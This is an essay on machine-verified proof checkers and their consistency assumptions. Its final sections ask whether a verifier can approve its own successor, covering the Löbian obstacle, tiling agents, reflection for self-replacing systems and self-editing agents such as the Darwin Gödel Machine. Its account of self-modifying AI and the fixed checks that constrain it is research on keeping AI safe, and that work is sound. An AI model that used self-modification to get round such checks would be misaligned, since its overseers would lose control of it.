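If the checker's logic is weak enough, the logic used to verify it already has the extra strength needed. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis verified the prover Milawa in HOL4 without any special assumption, because Milawa's logic resembles ACL2's and is weaker than HOL.

### Harrison's two consistency proofs

HOL Light's kernel has ten rules of inference, three axioms and two rules for making definitions. Harrison left out the rules for definitions and wrote HOL functions to match most of the remaining functions in the kernel's OCaml code. He then interpreted types as sets, as in the usual model of HOL, and showed rule by rule that everything derivable is true under this interpretation.

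The interpretation needs a universe of sets large enough to include every type. HOL can't prove that such a universe exists for its own types. It has types as large as ℕ, the power set of ℕ, the power set of that, and so on, but it can't prove that any single type is larger than all of them.

Harrison got around this in two ways, and so obtained two theorems:

- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent. The axiom provides a set that is larger than ℕ and also larger than the power set of any set smaller than itself. The level V(ω+ω) of the set hierarchy has this property, so ZFC proves the axiom.
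- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent. Here one individual is enough. There are two truth values, four functions from truth values to truth values, 16 functions from those to truth values, and so on. Every type is finite, so the whole hierarchy fits inside any infinite set, and HOL has one.

The two proofs are identical except at the beginning and the end. The extra axiom asserts that there is a set larger than ℕ such that every set smaller than it has a power set that is also smaller than it. ℕ has this second property too, because any set smaller than ℕ is finite and so has a finite power set.

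The second theorem is useful even though nobody does mathematics in HOL without infinity. According to Harrison, almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives have involved renaming variables, and such bugs lead to a contradiction with or without infinity.

One of his examples is a kernel that replaces type variables incorrectly. HOL treats two variables with the same name and different types as different variables. Suppose a function takes a truth value x and returns the variable x of type α. The x it returns is not its input, so HOL can prove that the function gives the same result for "true" as for "false". HOL also lets a user replace the type variable α by any type in a theorem. If a kernel replaces α by the type of truth values and does nothing else, the two variables become the same. The function then returns its input, and the theorem becomes the false statement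 that "true" equals "false".

The real kernel checks for such clashes. When it finds one, it stops, renames the function's input and starts again. The code for this is the most complicated in the part Harrison verified. It backtracks by raising exceptions, and it isn't obvious that the process ends. Harrison says his practical worries were about this code, and either of the two theorems would have exposed an error in it.

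Verifying HOL Light in HOL Light seems circular, because a bug might have let it accept a false theorem about its own correctness. Harrison replies that it would be a strange coincidence if a bug that nobody had noticed in any other proof affected this one. He adds that HOL Light can use software by Steven Obua to export its proofs in a form that Isabelle/HOL can check.

The second reply is stronger. Isabelle/HOL has a quite different internal design, so it is unlikely to have the same bug. Its logic is nearly the same, so this check can't reveal an inconsistency in HOL itself. But that possibility belongs to the second claim, and readers can judge it without trusting any code, since they only have to decide whether they believe that V(ω+ω) exists.

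Harrison called the work a proof of concept. His model left out definitions and some features of OCaml. At the time, an OCaml program could alter the characters of an existing string, and so could change a name inside a finished theorem.

### Definitions and a verified kernel

Definitions have also caused contradictions. Harrison mentions that early versions of HOL allowed the definition of a constant to contain a type variable that did not appear in the constant's own type. This let users define a truth value c as "any two objects of type α are equal", which is true if α is a type with one member and false if α is the type of natural numbers. Since c is a single constant, "true" again equals "false".

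In 2016, Kumar and colleagues extended Harrison's proof to cover definitions. They call a definition safe if every model of the theory before the definition can be extended to a model of the theory after it. The extended model keeps the old meanings and adds one for the new constant or type. A new constant gets the meaning of the expression that defines it. A new type gets the subset of an existing type that the definition picks out. HOL Light's rules forbid redefining a name, so no later definition can change an earlier one.

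Harrison had introduced the extra assumption by adding an axiom to HOL. Kumar and colleagues instead made it a hypothesis of their theorems, which have the form "if a membership relation satisfies the following conditions, then HOL is consistent". The conditions are the axioms of Zermelo set theory, with the axiom of infinity listed separately. This leaves HOL unchanged and makes the assumptions of each result explicit.

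Natural numbers, used as sets, meet every condition except infinity. The number n is a member of m if the nth binary digit of m, counting from 0 on the right, is 1. The number 0 is then the empty set. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its members are 0 and 2. Every set in this universe is finite, and HOL proves that the universe satisfies all the other axioms. It follows, without further assumptions, that HOL without infinity is consistent and remains so whatever definitions a user makes. For full HOL, the theorem still assumes that some universe satisfying the other axioms contains an infinite set.

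The second half of the project produced an actual kernel, in three layers:

1. The rules of HOL, with the proof that they preserve truth.
2. A set of functions in HOL that follow HOL Light's OCaml code closely, with a proof that any theorem they return is derivable by the rules.
3. The same functions in CakeML, a programming language whose meaning researchers have defined precisely in HOL. A tool translated the functions automatically and proved each translation correct.

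The lower two layers deal only with the claim about code and use no set theory. One kernel function, for example, takes a statement p and returns the theorem "p follows from p". The proof must show that if the function returns anything, p was a statement and the result matches the corresponding rule. The assumption about infinite sets appears only in the top layer, where Kumar and colleagues conclude that the axioms have a model.

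They did the proof in HOL4, which nobody had verified, and they acknowledge the objection that they were trusting one prover to verify a simpler one. Like Harrison, they answer that other checkers can repeat the proof. They also suggest running the proof through the verified kernel itself. This would come closer to self-verification than any prover had, but they admit that a broken kernel might accept a broken proof of its own correctness.

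The work also uncovered several errors in an earlier formal description of HOL's meaning, written for the prover ProofPower. It justified a more flexible rule for introducing constants, which the HOL provers could then adopt.

### Candle: from the kernel to machine code

A verified kernel is only part of a prover. In the LCF architecture, users write programs that run alongside the kernel, and the programming language has to stop these programs from forging theorems. The computer also runs machine code rather than CakeML, so a proof about the kernel's CakeML code is not enough. Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2022) solved both problems in *Candle*. They built a version of HOL Light around the verified kernel and proved a correctness theorem about the machine code that runs.

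A user can make any prover print text that looks like a theorem, and HOL Light also lets users replace the code that displays formulas. Candle therefore has a separate output channel that only the kernel can write to. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) explains that the channel's format is hard to read but unambiguous, and that each theorem is printed with the definitions and axioms it relies on. The main result is that everything on this channel is a theorem of HOL in the context of those definitions and axioms.

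The proof makes the LCF idea precise. Before Candle runs user code, it checks that the code doesn't use the protected channel or build types, terms or theorems directly. Abrahamsson proves that if code that passes this check starts in a state where all existing theorems are genuine, they remain genuine however long the code runs. User code can copy, store and pass around theorems, but it has to call the kernel to get a new one, and the kernel's functions are already known to be correct.

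The part of Candle that reads and runs a user's commands needs much less proof. Abrahamsson didn't have to prove that it displays the right text or reads input correctly, only that it never crashes in a way the language's definition leaves open. Most of the display code could therefore remain unverified without weakening the theorem.

The last step uses CakeML's compiler, which its developers have proved correct in HOL4. The correctness theorem extends the guarantee from the source program to the machine code, but not to the printing of results. The CakeML paper *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* notes that a function in a C file, which users can edit, does the printing. This function, the operating system and the processor remain in the trusted base.

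Verification can also make a larger kernel acceptable. Designers of provers usually have to choose between slow calculation inside the kernel and fast calculation outside it, where mistakes could go unnoticed. Abrahamsson and Myreen added a fast method of calculation to Candle's kernel and proved it correct. Abrahamsson also built a separate verified program that checks proofs exported from other HOL provers, so users of those systems can get verified checking without switching to Candle.

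The assumption about sets is still needed. In these proofs, a theorem is valid if it holds in every model of the definitions and axioms it relies on. If there were no models, every statement would be valid, including 0 = 1. So Candle's guarantee is useful only to a reader who believes that HOL's axioms have a model.

### Overloaded definitions in Isabelle/HOL

The same argument doesn't cover Isabelle/HOL, because of its overloaded definitions. The symbol 0, for instance, can stand for a number, a matrix or a pair of zeros. To allow this, Isabelle lets a user introduce a constant first and define it later. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that this led to a contradiction:

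1. Introduce a truth value c without defining it.
2. Define a new type T whose members are "true" and c.
3. Define c as "T has two different members".

If c is true, both members of T are "true", so T has only one member and c is false. If c is false, T has two different members, so c is true.

Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but only by tracking which constants appeared in the definitions of other constants. Here the circle goes through a type, because T depends on c and c depends on T. HOL Light's rules prevent this by not allowing users to add a definition to a constant that already exists.

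The fix was to track dependencies through types as well. A chain of dependencies is harmless if it ends. For example, one can define 0 for pairs as (0, 0), because this refers to 0 at simpler types. But if 0 at each type were defined in terms of 0 for pairs of that type, the chain would go on to pairs of pairs and never end. No program can tell in every case whether all such chains end, so Isabelle accepts only a restricted class of definitions for which it can check this.

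Kunčar and Popescu proved that if every chain ends, the definitions are consistent. Their model interprets each version of a constant separately, after everything it depends on. The usual model of HOL doesn't work here because it interprets a constant at all types at once, when the constant is introduced. Their model needs no larger sets than the usual one. In 2018 they proved the stronger result that these definitions add no new theorems about the original constants, which is what one expects of definitions.

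Johannes Åman Pohjola and Arve Gengelbach later checked a consistency proof of this kind in HOL4, building on the work of Kumar and colleagues, and verified a program that looks for circular definitions. These results concern Isabelle's logic, but Isabelle's implementation of it remains unverified. In 2021, Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf verified a separate checker for Isabelle's basic proof rules. They showed that the checker follows the rules, but did not claim that what the rules derive is true.

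The contradiction was unrelated to the strength of the logic, since the axioms were as trustworthy as those of HOL Light and a proof in much weaker arithmetic could have used the same three steps.

### MetaRocq and the assumption that evaluation ends

Unlike a checker for HOL, a checker for a dependent type theory such as Rocq's has to run programs to determine whether two types are the same, because types can contain programs. For example, a list of length 2 + 2 has the same type as a list of length 4, but the checker has to calculate 2 + 2 to confirm this. If such a calculation never ended, the checker would never finish.

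The MetaRocq project, formerly MetaCoq, describes Rocq's logic inside Rocq and verifies a checker for it. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues published the first version in 2020 and a stronger one in 2025, which proves that the checker accepts an expression if and only if the rules give it a type. The main assumption is that evaluating a well-typed expression always ends, whatever the order of the steps.

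This assumption implies that the logic is consistent. Suppose there were a proof of a false proposition that used no assumptions. Evaluating it would eventually produce a proof that can't be simplified further, and that proof would have to start with one of the basic ways of proving the proposition. But in Rocq, a false proposition is one with no basic ways of proving it, so no such proof exists. By Gödel's theorem, Rocq can't prove the assumption for its full logic unless Rocq is inconsistent.

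MetaRocq needs an assumption this strong because its checker is supposed to give an answer every time. Rocq accepts a function only if it always returns a result, so the checker couldn't be defined in Rocq without an argument that it stops. The claim that evaluation always ends is Π2, like the claims about System F and Goodstein sequences. The claim that the checker accepts only what the rules derive is Π1, and a checker that stopped after a fixed number of steps, even without an answer, could satisfy it without the assumption.

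The assumption also covers Rocq's check on recursive functions, which accepts a function only if its calls get smaller in an approved way. MetaRocq takes this check as given, along with a few properties it should have. The set-theoretic models also fail to cover this check fully. The verified checker omits Rocq's module system, one of its ways of handling universes, and the rule that treats f and "the function that takes x to f(x)" as the same. The work still led to a correction in Rocq, after Sozeau and colleagues found that the official checker rejected some expressions that the rules allow.

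For smaller type theories, no such assumption is necessary. In 2024, Arthur Adjedj and colleagues used Rocq to verify a checker for a version of Martin-Löf type theory with a single universe, and proved that evaluation ends. This is an example of Harrison's second method, which uses a system to verify a weaker relative of itself.

### Lean4Lean

Lean rules out MetaRocq's approach, because the assumption is false there. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a short expression that can keep evaluating forever. It uses the proposition ⊤, which says that every proposition implies itself. A proof of ⊤ is a function that takes a proposition A and a proof of A, and returns a proof of A. The example has two parts:

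- δ takes a proof z of ⊤. It applies z to the proposition "⊤ implies ⊤" and the obvious proof of it, which gives a function, and then applies that function to z.
- ω is a roundabout proof of ⊤. Given a proposition A and a proof of it, ω ignores the proof's content. Since A and "⊤ implies ⊤" are both true, Lean's axiom about equivalent propositions makes them equal. So ω takes δ, which is a proof of "⊤ implies ⊤", and converts it into a proof of A.

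By the definition of δ, evaluating δ(ω) first applies ω to "⊤ implies ⊤". This returns δ, converted from "⊤ implies ⊤" to itself. Lean removes a conversion from a proposition to itself, which leaves δ. The last step applies δ to ω, which gives δ(ω) again.

The example doesn't threaten Lean's consistency, since ⊤ is true and the set-theoretic model doesn't depend on evaluation. Lean also rarely has to evaluate proofs, because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. But the example means that a checker for Lean can't be guaranteed to reach an answer on every input. Carneiro's Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean, limits the number of steps and reports a failure if it reaches the limit. The limit may therefore cause it to reject a correct proof, but never to accept a wrong one.

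Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean partly because Lean 4 had lost the independent checkers that helped safeguard Lean 3. Lean 3 had several, and nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel during its release history. Those checkers stopped working when the developers rewrote Lean. The kernel also gained features such as fast arithmetic and more flexible inductive types, and some soundness bugs came with them. Lean4Lean can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official C++ kernel. Work on the project also uncovered a soundness bug in that kernel.

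Lean4Lean is a complete and useful second implementation, but its verification is unfinished. Carneiro has defined Lean's typing rules formally and proved some basic facts about them, for example that replacing a variable with an expression of the right type always gives a well-typed result, but two major parts of the verification are missing.

The first is a proof of unique typing, which is still a conjecture. The checker's correctness depends on at least some form of it. Under Lean's rules, two expressions are equal at a particular type, but the checker compares expressions without keeping track of the type. Suppose it finds that a equals b and that b equals c, and concludes that a equals c. If the first equality held at one type and the second at an unrelated type, the rules wouldn't support the conclusion. Unique typing guarantees that the two types are equal.

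The second missing part is the specification of inductive types, such as the natural numbers, lists and trees. Carneiro's formal rules have a place for the equations that come with these types, but don't yet define which equations are acceptable. Since nearly everything in Mathlib uses inductive types, no theorem yet shows that if the checker accepts Mathlib, its proofs follow Lean's rules. Anyone who runs Lean4Lean also relies on Lean's compiler, which, unlike CakeML's, has no correctness proof.

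Lean could follow Harrison's second method too. Carneiro's model interprets Lean with a limited number of universes in ZFC with a limited number of inaccessible cardinals, and Lean proves that this version of ZFC is consistent. So Lean should be able to prove that a version of itself with, say, ten universes is consistent. That would be enough for Mathlib if it still needs only the four or five universes that Carneiro once counted. Nobody seems to have written this proof in Lean, and the model would first have to cover Lean 4's newer features.

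### What each project covers

All the machine-checked results below also rely on the proof assistant that checked them, and on the hardware it ran on.

| Project | What it proves | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison | HOL Light's rules, in a model close to its code, derive no contradiction | A larger infinite set for full HOL; nothing extra without infinity | Definitions; some features of OCaml |
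| Kumar and colleagues | Definitions keep HOL consistent; a CakeML kernel returns only valid theorems | A universe of sets with an infinite member, for full HOL | Machine code; the rest of the prover |
| Candle | Everything the machine code sends to the kernel's channel is a valid theorem | The same, and an accurate model of the processor | The C code that prints; the operating system; ordinary display |
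| Isabelle/HOL consistency proofs | Overloaded definitions are consistent if every chain of dependencies ends | The same kind of sets as for HOL | Isabelle's own implementation |
| MetaRocq | The checker accepts exactly what the rules allow | Evaluation always ends; Rocq's check on recursive functions works | Modules; some rules about universes and functions |
| Lean4Lean | Basic facts about Lean's typing rules | Unique typing, for the planned correctness proof | Inductive types; consistency; the compiler |

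## Can a verifier approve its own successor?

In all of these projects, the checker stays the same after it is verified. A checker could also replace itself with a faster version if it first checks a proof that the new version is reliable. An AI system that acts only when it can prove an action safe would face the same question before building a more capable system to take over its work. Löb's theorem rules out the most natural kind of proof, that whatever the successor proves is true. A more modest kind of proof works, and the prover Milawa has used it to replace its own checker ten times.

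### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an AI system performs an action a only after finding a proof of "a is safe" in a formal system T. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule but searches for proofs much faster. Building the successor is itself an action, so the system needs a T-proof that the successor will only do safe things. The natural argument has three steps:

1. The successor performs an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
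2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So everything the successor does is safe.

Step 2 is a reflection principle. It requires T to prove, for every action a, "if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular action only if it already proves that the action is safe. A system that could approve its successor by this argument would therefore prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones.

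*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, named this problem the Löbian obstacle. The title refers to agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor.

The system could avoid step 2 by checking each of the successor's actions separately, but then the successor would have to wait for the slower system before every action. The system also can't predict all those actions in advance if the successor is better at finding proofs. In a technical report, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call a system's reasoning about a more intelligent future version of itself "Vingean reflection." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, announced the report in *New report* (2015).

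Another way out is to leave part of the system fixed. The successor may change everything except the proof checker and the code that decides on replacements, and a simple comparison of the two programs confirms that these are unchanged. A human designer then has to justify the fixed parts only once, using a stronger logic. But the system can never improve its checker or its logic.

### Successors with weaker logics

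A verifier that uses T can approve a successor by the general argument if the successor uses a weaker logic. In the sequence that starts with PA as T₀ and adds at each stage the statement that the previous theory is consistent, T₁₀ proves that T₉ is consistent. If T₉ is consistent, every Π1 statement it proves is true. A system that uses T₁₀ can therefore hand over to one that uses T₉ if the safety claims are Π1, such as "this program never sends that command".

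That successor can hand over to one that uses T₈, and so on. After ten replacements the verifier uses PA, and it can't use this method to approve another verifier that also uses PA. Each replacement also loses theorems, including the consistency of the successor's own logic, which its predecessor could prove.

Starting from a higher stage delays the last replacement but can't prevent it, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. For example, a verifier that uses T_ω, which combines all the finite stages, can approve a successor that uses T_n for any n, but only n replacements remain after that.

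An artificial sequence of systems can go on forever, with each system justifying the next and none falling below a chosen minimum strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two such sequences. A simple construction shows how this is possible. For each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, let Uₙ be PA plus the axiom "if no number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove the condition for any particular n by a finite calculation. So each Uₙ proves that the next system is consistent, and all of them contain PA.

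The proof that U₀ is consistent uses ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), which adds to ZFC the false axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. In this system, some number N is the first to encode a contradiction in ZFC. The condition fails at N, so U_N proves no more than PA. The system before U_N adds only the true statement that U_N is consistent. Working backward, ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves that U₀ is consistent. If U₀ were inconsistent, ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) would also prove that, by reproducing the contradiction. But ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent if ZFC is, so U₀ must be consistent too. Consistent extensions of PA prove only true Π1 statements, so U₁ is consistent because U₀ proves it is, and the same argument applies to each later system in turn.

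This avoids a fixed limit on the number of replacements, but each system is still weaker than the one before. The extra axiom is also hard to justify as a design choice, because it makes confidence in a successor depend on whether ZFC is consistent, which has nothing to do with the successor.

### Upgrades that add no theorems

A proof checker can approve a new checker by proving that whatever the new one accepts already has a proof in the old style. It doesn't have to prove that what the new checker accepts is true. The new checker then accepts shorter proofs of the same theorems. T can often prove that the old-style proofs exist by showing how to expand each shortcut into old steps. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the argument doesn't require T to prove that its own theorems are true.

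The logician Martin Davis and the computer scientist Jacob Schwartz analyzed such upgrades in a 1979 paper. According to Davis's posting *retaining "certainty"* (2003), the paper is about how to keep certainty when adding more powerful proof methods to a checker. In *mechanical theorem metachecking* (2008), Davis responds to a question about a program that a formal system F proves will output only theorems of F. The questioner wanted to know when it is safe to use the program as a new rule of proof. Davis recommended the 1979 paper, saying that it proves a suitable theorem.

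If T proves that everything the new checker accepts has a proof in T, the upgrade is safe as long as T is 1-consistent. This means that whenever T proves that some number passes a computable test, such a number exists. When the new checker accepts a proof of a sentence, T proves that the sentence has a proof in T. That is a claim that some number passes a computable test, so the proof in T exists. Consistency alone is not enough. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but it proves its own inconsistency, and therefore that every sentence has a proof in it. It would approve any replacement, even a checker that accepts 0 = 1.

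T only has to be consistent, provided it proves that a particular program turns every new proof into a correct old one within a stated time limit. That claim is a Π1 statement, so if T is consistent and proves it, it is true.

### Milawa's eleven checkers

Milawa, a simplified relative of ACL2, implements this kind of upgrade. Its 1,700-line Lisp kernel has a command called `switch` that installs a new proof checker. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) explains that a user must first prove the new checker's fidelity claim: whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, the original checker would accept some proof of the same formula.

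One of the new rules turns "A or B" into "B or A". The original checker needs two steps for this. The first introduces "not A, or A" by a basic rule, and the second combines it with "A or B" by a cut to get "B or A". Jared Davis, who created Milawa, wrote a function that takes any proof of "A or B" and builds a proof of "B or A" using these two steps. He then proved that the output is always a well-formed proof of "B or A" that the original checker accepts. A new checker can therefore accept the swap as a single step.

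The second checker adds 26 simple rules like this one. Proving its fidelity claim still took 4,188 theorems, whose proofs fill 1.7 gigabytes. Each later checker adds rules that would have been impractical to verify earlier, until the eleventh can carry out a whole proof search as one step. To measure the benefit, Davis built the same proof about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions at different levels.

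| Checker | Main addition | Size (millions of Lisp pairs) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | Gave up after using more than 25 GB | |
| 2 | Simple logical rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 6 | Splitting into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | All remaining proof methods | 27 | 163 |

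The current checker verifies the proof of each fidelity claim, but the claim always refers to the original checker. All eleven therefore accept the same theorems, and the logic's strength stays the same. Davis's website, Kookamara, calls the result "self verifying" because he used the final prover to find the proofs about the earlier checkers. The original checker can verify the first of these proofs without relying on the program that found them, so the process isn't circular.

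A fidelity claim is about a function in Milawa's logic, but after a switch the computer runs a Lisp program. The kernel creates that program from the function's definition, so that any result the program returns matches the logic. Some functions in the logic can't run, such as one that picks a proof of any provable formula. The kernel gives these a program that stops with an error.

Davis and Myreen used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows the logic, and that their Lisp system, Jitawa, runs the kernel correctly. Soundness includes 1-consistency, so any fidelity claim Milawa proves is true. Their final theorem covers about 8,200 machine instructions and states that Milawa never proves anything false, however anyone uses the `switch` command. It assumes that a model of part of the processor is accurate and that about 200 lines of C and 200 lines of assembly work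 correctly. A complete run through all eleven checkers takes five days on Jitawa, roughly eight times as long as on a leading unverified Lisp system.

It is less clear how much other provers would gain. In *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (1995), Harrison argued that nobody had shown that the LCF approach, which carries out every step in full, was inadequate, or that reflection was useful in practice. Milawa's failed attempt at level 1 shows that its full proofs can become unmanageable. But Milawa must store complete proofs, while LCF provers need not, and Davis and Myreen expect proofs in higher-order logic to be much shorter.

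### Reflection for HOL

Conservative upgrades can't make the logic stronger. To accept a successor that proves new theorems, a checker needs evidence that those theorems are true, so it again needs the reflection principle. Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015) obtains such principles in HOL4 by assuming a large infinite type.

Outer HOL is the logic that HOL4 implements, and inner HOL is a description of that same logic, written in outer HOL. The aim is to prove in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ. Kumar and his colleagues had already proved that every theorem of inner HOL is true in any model of it, given a suitable universe of sets. They still needed a reason to believe that such a universe exists, and a proof that φ means the same inside the model as outside.

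Fallenstein and Kumar assume that some type µ has the size of an inaccessible cardinal, and they prove that such a type can serve as a universe satisfying the set theory axioms they need. An inaccessible cardinal is far larger than necessary, since V(ω+ω) is enough for a model of HOL. They chose it because set theorists have long studied inaccessible cardinals, which gives users more reason to believe that the axioms make sense.

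To handle the meaning of φ, they wrote a program that takes a statement and proves that it is true in the model exactly when it is true outside the model. The program starts with the smallest parts of the statement and works up. For example, once it has matched a function and an input with their copies in the model, a general theorem matches the function's result with its copy. The program also repeats the user's definitions inside the model, so that the statement can use defined types and constants. The only exception is anything that involves µ, because the model is inside µ and can't contain a copy of it.

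The program also works when φ is false, in which case the theorem "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ" implies that inner HOL doesn't prove φ. If φ is a contradiction, the theorem implies that inner HOL is consistent, which is why outer HOL needs the assumption about µ. Inner HOL can't use that assumption, so the reflection principle works only once. A successor that relied on one inaccessible cardinal would have to be approved in a system that assumes two.

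### Leaving the number of replacements open

Fallenstein and Kumar address this problem by making the number of inaccessible cardinals a variable. They consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file, but may replace itself with any new version that comes with a suitable proof. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and any versions it permits behave safely for t replacements. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t distinct inaccessible cardinals. The operating system installs version v only if it has a proof in HOL of "for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v)".

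Fallenstein and Kumar prove a reflection principle for this situation: if inner HOL proves that statement, then for every t, L(t+1) implies Safe(t, v). The extra cardinal is the price of reflection. To verify the first version, v₀, one can then argue as follows:

1. Prove directly that v₀ is safe before any replacement, which is Safe(0, v₀).
2. For t + 1 replacements, assume L(t+1), and suppose that v₀ installs some version v.
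3. It had a proof of the required statement about v, so by the reflection principle, v is safe for t replacements.
4. Therefore v₀ is safe for t + 1 replacements.

Reflection raises the number of cardinals by one, but installing v uses up one replacement, so the two changes cancel out. The conclusion is "for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v₀)", the same statement that v₀ requires of its successors. The same argument applies to the version after v. The logic remains HOL, and the number of replacements has no fixed limit.

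This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because no version proves L(t). Anyone who wants to conclude that the system is safe, rather than safe if L(t) holds, has to believe L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption, provides a model in which L(t) holds for every t.

The same method works in arithmetic without large cardinals. Add to PA a symbol κ for some unspecified number, and for each property φ the axiom "if κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)". The axioms are trivially true if κ is 0. So anything the system proves about κ is true of 0, which makes the axioms true if κ is 1, and so on for every number. A claim that an action is safe doesn't mention κ, so lowering κ doesn't affect it. The system can therefore approve a successor with the same axioms if κ > 0, but it can't prove that κ > 0, and approving a successor's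 successor requires the stronger assumption that κ > 1.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented their reflection principles in about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. They discussed the operating system only as an example, and left building a real self-replacing system to future work. In 2016, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy compiled reviews of the paper. MIRI said in its response that Kumar was leading the follow-up project and that it had been "slow going" because of rough edges in HOL. The method also doesn't help anyone define Safe or show that the definition describes the real machine.

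### Weaker forms of trust

Other proposals change what a system has to prove about its successor. Weaver extends arithmetic with a symbol for "assertible", which roughly means that there is good reason to accept a statement. The extended system can establish in this sense that its own reasoning is sound. But it can't generally infer "this action is safe" from "it is assertible that this action is safe", so its designer has to decide that assertible safety is enough to act on.

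*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules for belief. Its agents never believe contradictions, but they don't always know whether they know something. So the third derivability condition, which Löb's proof needs, no longer holds for their beliefs, and Löb's theorem can't be derived. This approach may suit a person or a robot with imperfect information, but it doesn't help a checker for an ordinary formal system, because provability there satisfies the third condition.

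A third approach replaces proof with probability. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI described logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as it finds more proofs. If the probabilities are treated as prices in a betting market, no efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

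Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm eventually treats its own later probabilities as reliable. On the assumption that it will give a statement a probability above 90% tomorrow, it gives that statement a probability of at least about 90% today. Otherwise, a strategy could make money by betting on the difference. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent proof-based system from proving that whatever it proves is true.

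The words "at least about" prevent the usual paradoxes. Take the statement "on day n, the probability of this statement is below 90%". If its probability were clearly below 90%, the statement would be true and underpriced. If its probability were clearly above 90%, the statement would be false and overpriced. The probabilities of such statements get closer and closer to 90% as n grows, and the theorem about self-trust therefore uses a slightly blurred threshold.

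The guarantee holds only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to run. It also concerns the same algorithm at a later time, so it gives no criterion for trusting a newly designed successor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, still treat an agent's reasoning about itself as an open obstacle in the theory of agents that are part of the world they model.

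In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Abram Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport move from beliefs to decisions. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but add that he didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would do so. These are basic results about idealized agents, and nobody could yet use them to approve a particular program.

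### Gödel machines and testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known design for a program that rewrites itself on the basis of proofs in 2003. His Gödel machine starts with a program for solving problems and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its own hardware and software, its environment and its goals. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates how it works:

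1. The search program looks for a new piece of code and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.
2. A built-in instruction checks the proof, and also checks that the time for the switch hasn't passed.
3. The new code takes over. It may rewrite almost everything, including the search program.

Schmidhuber proved that every such switch is globally optimal. The theorem adds little to the proof in step 1, which must already show that switching is better than continuing to search, including the chance of finding any better code later. If the axioms are wrong about the environment, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about what will happen. Hibbard (2014) objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation, since both depend on what the system has learned from observation.

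The Löbian obstacle also remains. If the new code will itself act on proofs, a proof that it is an improvement has to establish something about how those actions turn out. The machine can't do this by assuming that whatever its axioms prove is true. It would have to find a more specific argument, or make only changes that leave its later decisions easy to predict. The design doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any useful change.

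Recent self-improving systems have dropped the proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a language-model coding agent that edits its own code and keeps a collection of the resulting versions. It tests each new version on programming tasks and uses the score in place of a proof. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. A similar system, SICA, went from 17% to 53% on another part. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the code around the language model, which stays frozen.

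Tests on finitely many tasks can't establish a Π1 claim such as "this agent never deletes a user's files", and they can also mislead about ordinary performance. If an agent tries hundreds of changes, some will score well by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. The user chooses a total risk, say 5%, and the system divides it among all future tests. It could allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The twentieth test would then have a risk of about 1 in 20 million. Accepting a change at that level takes far more evidence, so the system might reject many real improvements.

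The limit holds only if each test remains valid after everything the system has already seen and done. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) identifies a related danger when an agent's changes to itself also change which future versions it can reach. If the range of reachable versions grows too large for the amount of test data, a better score no longer shows that a new version is better.

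The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent can edit its own tools and methods, but not the outer process that selects versions and decides which to keep. An operating system that is forbidden to change its replacement mechanism is restricted in the same way. The machine's designers still have to judge for themselves whether the outer process is good.

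## What has gone wrong in machine-checked proofs?

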